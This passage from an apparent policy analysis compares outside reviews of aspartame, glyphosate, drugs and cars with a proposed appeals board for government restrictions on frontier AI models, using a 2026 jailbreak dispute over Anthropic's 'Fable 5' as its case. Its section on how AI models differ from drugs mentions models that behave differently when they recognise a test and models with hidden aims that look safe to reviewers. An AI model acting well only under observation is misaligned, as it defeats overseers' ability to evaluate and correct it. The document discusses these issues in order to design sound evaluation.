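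The rule also applies to evidence of harm. IARC relied on three studies of people that linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer, either overall or in important subgroups. None measured aspartame itself, and JECFA noted that lifestyle or reverse causation might explain such findings. For instance, people whose weight already puts them at risk of liver disease may be more likely to choose diet drinks. That would bias all three studies in the same direction, so their agreement does not rule it out. Randomized trials of sweeteners would avoid this problem, and JECFA's experts have asked for them.

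JECFA's 2023 decision is still better evidence than a reaffirmation of its 1981 decision alone would have been, because JECFA had to consider large studies of people and newer animal experiments that could have shown the original limit was too high. That later evidence is weak in places, but it was not available to Hayes and did not come from Searle.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in the 1970s. In 2015, IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", one step above aspartame's category. EFSA concluded later that year that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people, and the US EPA also judged it unlikely to cause cancer. The difference between hazard and risk cannot fully explain this dispute, because EFSA also assessed the hazard.

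The regulators' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests. Pesticide law requires manufacturers to test their products, and EFSA and the EPA relied largely on the same long-term rat and mouse studies that manufacturers had submitted. The agencies' scientists could correct one another's statistics or reading of a tumour count, but no agency, however many read the files, could have discovered from them that a laboratory had left something out.

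IARC depended less on these studies because it considers only publicly available evidence, so its disagreement is informative. But this policy also meant that IARC could not use manufacturers' reports that governments had not released in sufficient detail. The full reports often contain more detail about individual animals than journal articles do. Each side therefore had evidence that the other lacked or gave less weight. The disagreement would be better tested if both assessed the same complete set of studies under criteria they had published beforehand.

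Besides the manufacturers' studies, regulators and others often cited a 2000 review by three scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that glyphosate was not a health risk to people at typical levels of exposure. The journal retracted it in 2025. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, quotes the editor's reasons. The editor said that the review's conclusions rested "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies available at the time, and that Monsanto employees had apparently written some of it without credit. The food policy scholar Nestle (2026) reports that the editor was also concerned that Monsanto might have made undisclosed payments to the three scientists.

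The review added no data, only new listed authors, and if Monsanto's employees wrote it, it was not an independent assessment either. An article written this way would have supported Monsanto's studies whether or not they were sound. Long before the retraction, anyone who cited both the studies and the review in support of glyphosate was already counting the same evidence twice.

Even so, the review remained influential. Its ghostwriting became public nearly a decade before the retraction, and AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* reports that organisations including the EPA continued to cite it for years. Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* reports that Health New Zealand used it in a 2024 guideline as evidence of low acute toxicity. The researchers who asked for the retraction in July 2025 were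 concerned that nobody had done so before.

The retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. It removes a summary of experiments but not the experiments themselves, so a regulator that had read the original studies has lost very little. The EPA said that its next assessment would not rely on the review and that it had considered more than 6,000 studies in reaching its conclusions, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But the number of studies, like the number of agencies, matters less than how many of them could have revealed a mistake in the others.

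Some toxicologists think the journal was wrong to retract the paper, and Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call on it to reverse the decision in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. The many signatories include university scientists and people who work for consultancies or companies. Their affiliations do not make them wrong, but their number should add little weight, because people who sign the same text have not necessarily examined the question separately.

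### Correcting a procedure and earning trust

A second review can be worthwhile even if it adds little evidence about the product. The glyphosate retraction corrected the public record of who wrote a paper and on what basis, which matters to anyone who relies on scientific journals. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal of the alcohol treatment Hopveus because of a conflict of interest. The ruling provided no evidence about whether the medicine worked, but D & A Pharma was entitled to an impartial hearing even if an impartial committee would also have refused the medicine.

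A second review can raise public trust whether or not it adds evidence. People who suspect a cover-up may reasonably feel reassured when outsiders examine the files, and that reassurance rests on evidence if the outsiders would probably have found a cover-up. But trust may also rise because a panel has famous members or because several agencies have repeated the same conclusion. A company or government that mainly wants to reassure people has a reason to choose a review that relies on fame or repetition, since it is cheaper than a new experiment and less likely to produce bad news.

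Trust can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. On 14 July 2023, people learned both that aspartame was possibly carcinogenic and that the amount they could safely consume had not changed. They could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the experts could not make up their minds.

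## How the procedures compare and which parts suit frontier AI

The seven disputes below lasted between 18 days and six and a half years. The rosiglitazone column covers only the American review.

| | Aspartame | Depo-Provera | Rosiglitazone | Toyota | Lecanemab | Ataluren | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened the review | FDA, after two objectors' challenge | FDA, after the maker's challenge | FDA, by an order to the maker | NHTSA | The maker, by right | The maker twice, the European Commission once | Nobody; the two sides negotiated |
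| Who chose the reviewers | The Commissioner, from the parties' lists | The Commissioner, from the parties' lists | The maker | NHTSA | The committee that had refused the drug | The committee that had refused the drug | The two sides |
| Question | Is it safe to allow in food? | Is it safe enough for general sale? | Did the trial's judges classify events correctly? | Can the electronics cause unintended acceleration? | Do benefits outweigh risks in a narrower group? | Is the benefit well enough confirmed? | Never published |
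| Evidence allowed | Existing studies and testimony | Existing studies and testimony | The trial's files, with a few additions | New tests and supervised access to source code | Data available at the first opinion | Mostly the same trials and registries | Amazon's report and private tests |
| Burden of proof | Maker | Maker | No formal rule | Regulator | Maker | Maker | Developer, in practice |
| Interim measure | Off the market | Off the market as a contraceptive | On sale with restrictions | On sale | Off the market | On sale | Off the market |
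| Time taken | 6½ years | 6½ years | 3 years | 11 months | 16 weeks | 13 months | 18 days |
| Did the result bind anyone? | No, the Commissioner could replace it | No, the Commissioner could replace it | No | No | No, the Commission decided | No, the Commission decided | Yes, as the department's own decision |
| Outcome | Board against, Commissioner in favour | Board against, maker withdrew | Same result, most restrictions lifted | No electronic cause found | Recommended for fewer patients | Four negative opinions | Controls lifted after a new safeguard |

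Preparation took most of the time in the aspartame case. The EMA was faster because it had legal deadlines and a committee already in place. Even if everyone kept to the timetable, the FDA's rules for boards would be too slow for an AI model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the parties have 30 days to nominate members and 10 more to comment on each other's nominees, and the FDA must give 15 days' notice of the first hearing. Those steps alone could take 55 days, three times as long as the whole dispute over Fable 5.

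The reviewers' task seems to have mattered more than who chose them. The aspartame board ruled against the side that had nominated most of its members. GSK hired the Duke doctors, but the task the FDA had set limited their work more, because a readjudication could not correct for the trial's open-label design.

None of the outside reviewers made the final decision. The FDA's Commissioner overruled the aspartame board without mentioning his own advisers' doubts. Making the board's decision binding would have prevented this, but requiring him to answer those doubts in public might have been enough.

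### Where an AI model is unlike a drug or a car

Aspartame was the same molecule in 1981 as in 1974, so old evidence about it still applied. By contrast, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within two and a half weeks of the order. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. Reviewers therefore need a copy of the model and its safeguards as they were when the official made the finding, or the two sides may argue about different products.

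A frozen copy can't include every safeguard. Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch people misusing Fable 5, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A frozen copy has no customers to monitor, so reviewers would have to judge the monitoring from past records or staged attacks.

In one respect, AI models are easier to re-examine than most products. Repeating a two-year rat study takes another two years, but engineers with enough computing power can run the same model thousands of times in a day, each time from an identical starting point. A second review can therefore have new people and new evidence within a week, so it would make little sense to limit an AI board to the first decision-maker's file, as the EMA does in its re-examinations.

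A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as METR suspected of Claude Opus 4.6. Studies of tumours in rats don't have this problem, because the tumours don't depend on whether the rat recognises a laboratory. The problem is most serious when the dispute is about the model's own aims, because a model that behaved well only in tests would look safe to every reviewer. It matters less in a dispute over a jailbreak. If a tester gets a working exploit out of the model, the safeguards have failed, even if the model recognised the test. A failed attempt is less conclusive, since the model might have refused only because it recognised a test. Testers can make recognition less likely by using real software and the same interface as customers, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

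Testers should also keep their problems secret so that developers cannot train models on them, though secrecy helps only if the problems measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and compared public tests with private ones. Keeping the contents private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the tests rewarded. The paper offers the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

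### Secrecy, expertise and access

The FDA's boards hear evidence in public and deliberate in private. Open hearings are unsuitable for many AI disputes. In a dispute over a jailbreak, for example, a public hearing could teach attackers the technique, and some of the evidence might be classified. The board could still publish written reasons if it gave the parties a full version and explained in the public version what it had left out and why, as METR did for the passages Anthropic withheld.

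Finding reviewers would be harder than it was for food additives. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Experts outside the companies may already have taken a position. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped with thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Any of those testers who had missed Amazon's jailbreak would have some reason to call it minor.

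The European rule that a decision can be invalidated if even one of its experts has a stake in a rival product would exclude many of these people. The FDA's procedure partly solves this by letting its boards consult anyone with relevant knowledge, but only at an announced hearing where the participants can respond. An engineer from a competing company could explain how a classifier works without voting, and the developer could point out the engineer's interest.

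Developers rarely give outsiders all the access they want. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and will choose which employees Apollo can talk to. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have about the same access as an employee studying similar questions, but OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come mainly from the announcements.

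An AI board would need a legal right to this access. Under the FDA's rules, a party that does not make a good-faith effort to disclose its files loses its right to a hearing. That penalty would deter a developer that wanted its model back from withholding files, but not a government department whose order would stay in force without a hearing. A department that withheld its evidence should lose the order instead.

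### A possible board, step by step

The following hypothetical board would hear disputes over government findings about frontier models in the United States. It combines the FDA's early disclosure, nominations by both sides and written dissents with the EMA's strict deadline and the Duke team's blinded judging.

1. A developer could appeal against any order restricting its model, or against a request it felt unable to refuse. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and a company that goes along with such a request has no order to challenge. Outside researchers could contest a decision to clear a model if they had demonstrated a specific danger that another team could reproduce.

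2. Within hours, the developer would seal a copy of the model and its safeguards. It would send the board a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

3. The board would put the disputed question in writing after hearing from both sides. For Fable 5, it might have been: "Does the reported technique let an attacker find or exploit software flaws that other publicly available models cannot?"

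4. Each side would choose one member from a standing pool of experts with security clearances, and those two would choose the chair. Under the FDA's rules, the parties can already agree to use a standing committee. Members would publish their employers, investments and funding. Anyone who had recently worked for the developer or a direct competitor, or had tested the model before release, would stand aside.

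5. The department and the developer would give the members everything relevant in their files, including classified material. The board would run the sealed model on its own computers where possible. If the model had to stay on the developer's machines, the board would encrypt its tools and results, as NASA did at Toyota.

6. The board would have 14 days. If it missed the deadline, the order would lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it with new written reasons.

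7. Two teams would run the tests separately. People who did not know which model had produced each answer would score the results, after assistants had removed any clues.

8. The board would publish its reasons, its degree of confidence and any dissents, leaving out only what would help an attacker or reveal classified information.

9. The Secretary would have three days to accept the findings or explain in public why not.

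The board would report on facts and probabilities, and the Secretary would decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the Secretary thinks leaving a dangerous model on sale would be nine times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one. Withdrawing a model is then better whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the two expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Anthropic could argue that the figure of nine was too high without disputing any of the board's tests.

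The number of tests limits what the board can conclude. Suppose it collected 60 flaws that Mythos 5 could find and other public models could not. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found none of them, the board could say with 95 per cent confidence that the model would find at most about 5 per cent of such flaws. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 flaws, which could be hard to collect in a week.

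### The Fable 5 dispute with a board: an illustration

The right-hand column below is invented. It assumes that the board already existed on 12 June 2026 and that both sides cooperated.

| Date | What happened | What the board might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 12 June | Anthropic received the order and took both models offline | Anthropic appeals and seals copies; the department hands over Amazon's report |
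| Sat 13 June | Anthropic sent staff to Washington that weekend | Each side picks a member, the two members pick a chair, and all three declare their interests |
| Sun 14 June | | The board circulates a draft question and settles the wording |
| Mon 15 June | | Amazon's researchers demonstrate the jailbreak at a closed hearing |
| Tue 16 June | Talks stalled but soon resumed | The board says whether any evidence concerns Mythos 5's trusted users |
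| Wed 17 to Fri 19 June | | The first team tries the jailbreak on harder flaws |
| Sat 20 and Sun 21 June | | The second team repeats the tests, and scorers judge the answers blind |
| Mon 22 June | | Both sides comment on the results |
| Tue 23 June | A customer sued | The board holds a second closed hearing |
| Wed 24 and Thu 25 June | | The members vote and write their reasons |
| Fri 26 June | Secretary Lutnick let a group of organisations use Mythos 5 again | The board publishes its decision |
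| Sat 27 to Mon 29 June | | Lutnick publishes his answer |
| Tue 30 June | The department lifted the controls | |

If the board had found no added danger and Lutnick had accepted that finding on 29 June, the controls on Fable 5 would have ended one day earlier than they did. The main benefit would have been that the public learned what question officials were asking and how the jailbreak performed on difficult flaws, which Anthropic's published tests did not cover.

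Mythos 5 might have returned ten days earlier, because the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. If officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, they would have had to put that reason in writing, and Anthropic could have answered it.

The review could have taken longer than this timetable allows. Under the order, a board member without US citizenship or permanent residence might have needed an export licence. Anthropic would also probably have submitted its new classifier partway through the review, and the board would then have needed a few more days to test the repaired version separately.

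The fourteen-day deadline would also be too short for some disputes. It might be enough to test one jailbreak, but probably not to find out whether a model has hidden aims. METR needed about three weeks to review Anthropic's sabotage report, mostly without new tests.

### The case against such a board

A board could slow down safety work, because the developer's engineers would have to prepare evidence when they could be repairing the model, and officials might put off urgent action to assemble a file that could survive an appeal. An appeal should therefore be optional, and the first order should need only a short written explanation. The public would lose little protection during a review, since the order would stay in force. The parties could also settle before the board decided, and the public might then learn as little as it did in June 2026. To avoid this, the board could publish any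 tests it had finished.

A board could also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If scientists cleared a model and attackers then used it against a hospital, the Secretary could blame the scientists, and they could say they had only answered the question they were asked. Leaving the final decision with the Secretary only reduces this problem, because a Secretary who disagreed with the board might be afraid to overrule it, knowing that the developer's lawyers would quote its findings.

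The courts already provide independent review, which is another objection to a board. Judges can force the government to produce evidence, and in some cases they can appoint a neutral expert. But a court hearing a challenge to the Fable 5 order might decide only whether Lutnick had the legal authority for it, and judges usually defer to agencies on technical predictions. If Congress adopted Anthropic's plan, which would require a judge's approval before a suspension, the board might be most useful as the judge's technical adviser. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could advise the department's hearing officer instead.

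Capture is the most serious objection, because a board that came to serve the companies or the government would lend its authority to whatever they wanted. In a September paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology warns about capture and about rules that protect established companies from competition (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). At a California hearing, a METR staff member said auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

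A panel of experts advising California's governor suggests letting state officials assign auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. This is a sensible protection for routine audits but would be a poor one for appeals, because the official's own finding would be in dispute. The same panel recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. If the state also chose who reviewed that order, it would have the same conflict of interest as a company that chooses its own auditor.

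Pressure can also come from the government. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in La Nación, says that the US government hired and fired a director of its AI testing centre within days in April 2026, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The experts in the board's pool would need more secure positions than these directors had.

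### Testing the board's independence

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The board has 20 members and judges those decisions against Meta's own rules and international human rights law. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, argues that AI companies need similar bodies. Yoshino and Lemos want these bodies to have funding that nobody can withdraw, control over their own membership, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. The bodies should also apply outside standards, draw members from around the world and publish their reasons. Under this proposal, the company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest.

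The hypothetical AI board meets only some of these criteria. It would publish its reasons, and the Secretary would have to respond. Members of its pool could serve staggered terms and elect new members, although a group that picks its own successors may become insular. Congress could cut the board's budget after an unwelcome decision, so a levy that developers paid in advance would be safer than a yearly grant.

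Two other criteria are difficult to satisfy. Security clearance requirements would exclude most foreign experts from any part of a review that involved secret material, even though an American order can cut off users worldwide. There is also no fully independent standard for the board to apply yet. No single company controls the Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks, but the Forum is an industry body. The government could adopt a revised version after public comment, so that neither side could change the standard during a dispute.

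The board's decisions would not bind the Secretary, which Yoshino and Lemos would consider a weakness. But Yoshino said in a *Scaling Laws* discussion (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the Oversight Board's recommendations had influenced Meta more than its binding decisions had. Many of the binding decisions corrected obvious errors, while the recommendations addressed the causes of those errors. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations.

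That record is encouraging, but it comes from the board itself and is weak evidence of how a government department would respond. Meta deals with its board repeatedly and may value the relationship, whereas a Secretary might face the AI board only once, in a dispute where the White House had already taken a side. Requiring a public answer would still make it harder for the Secretary to ignore the board without explanation.

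Frazier doubted that many people have the knowledge, time and resources to oversee AI companies. Yoshino expected the companies not to create anything like the Oversight Board until a large crisis forced them to, as had happened at Meta. Klonick said other social media companies had considered creating their own boards but decided against it because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was. This suggests that if review were voluntary, the companies under the least public pressure would go unreviewed. Congress would have to create a board for government findings anyway.

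The United Nations' scientific panel on AI shows that careful membership rules may not be enough to demonstrate a body's independence. The panel has 40 unpaid members, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints for three years. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The call excluded UN employees but listed no ban on employees of AI companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the Assembly made the appointments.

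The panel published a preliminary report in 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report named the panel's donors but not the amounts or conditions of their gifts, and included no declarations of individual members' interests. They also thought the panel had played down its disagreements, because the report noted only that "no member endorses every point". They said none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea of having one.

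In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a conclusion, but readers could have judged them for themselves if the panel had published each member's interests from the start. The EMA already publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database.

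Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel's evidence is also relevant to an AI board. The panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. A board that relied only on Anthropic's tests would have the same problem, however independent its members were. The board could largely avoid this by running its own tests on the sealed copy, if the copy was complete.

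Tucker and colleagues also want a firm separation between the panel's scientists and its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy goals. The FDA's boards get administrative support from the offices of the Commissioner and the agency's chief counsel, and the chief counsel also settles their legal questions. If an AI board depended on the Commerce Department in the same way, a party to disputes like the one over Fable 5 would run the board's office and advise it on the law.
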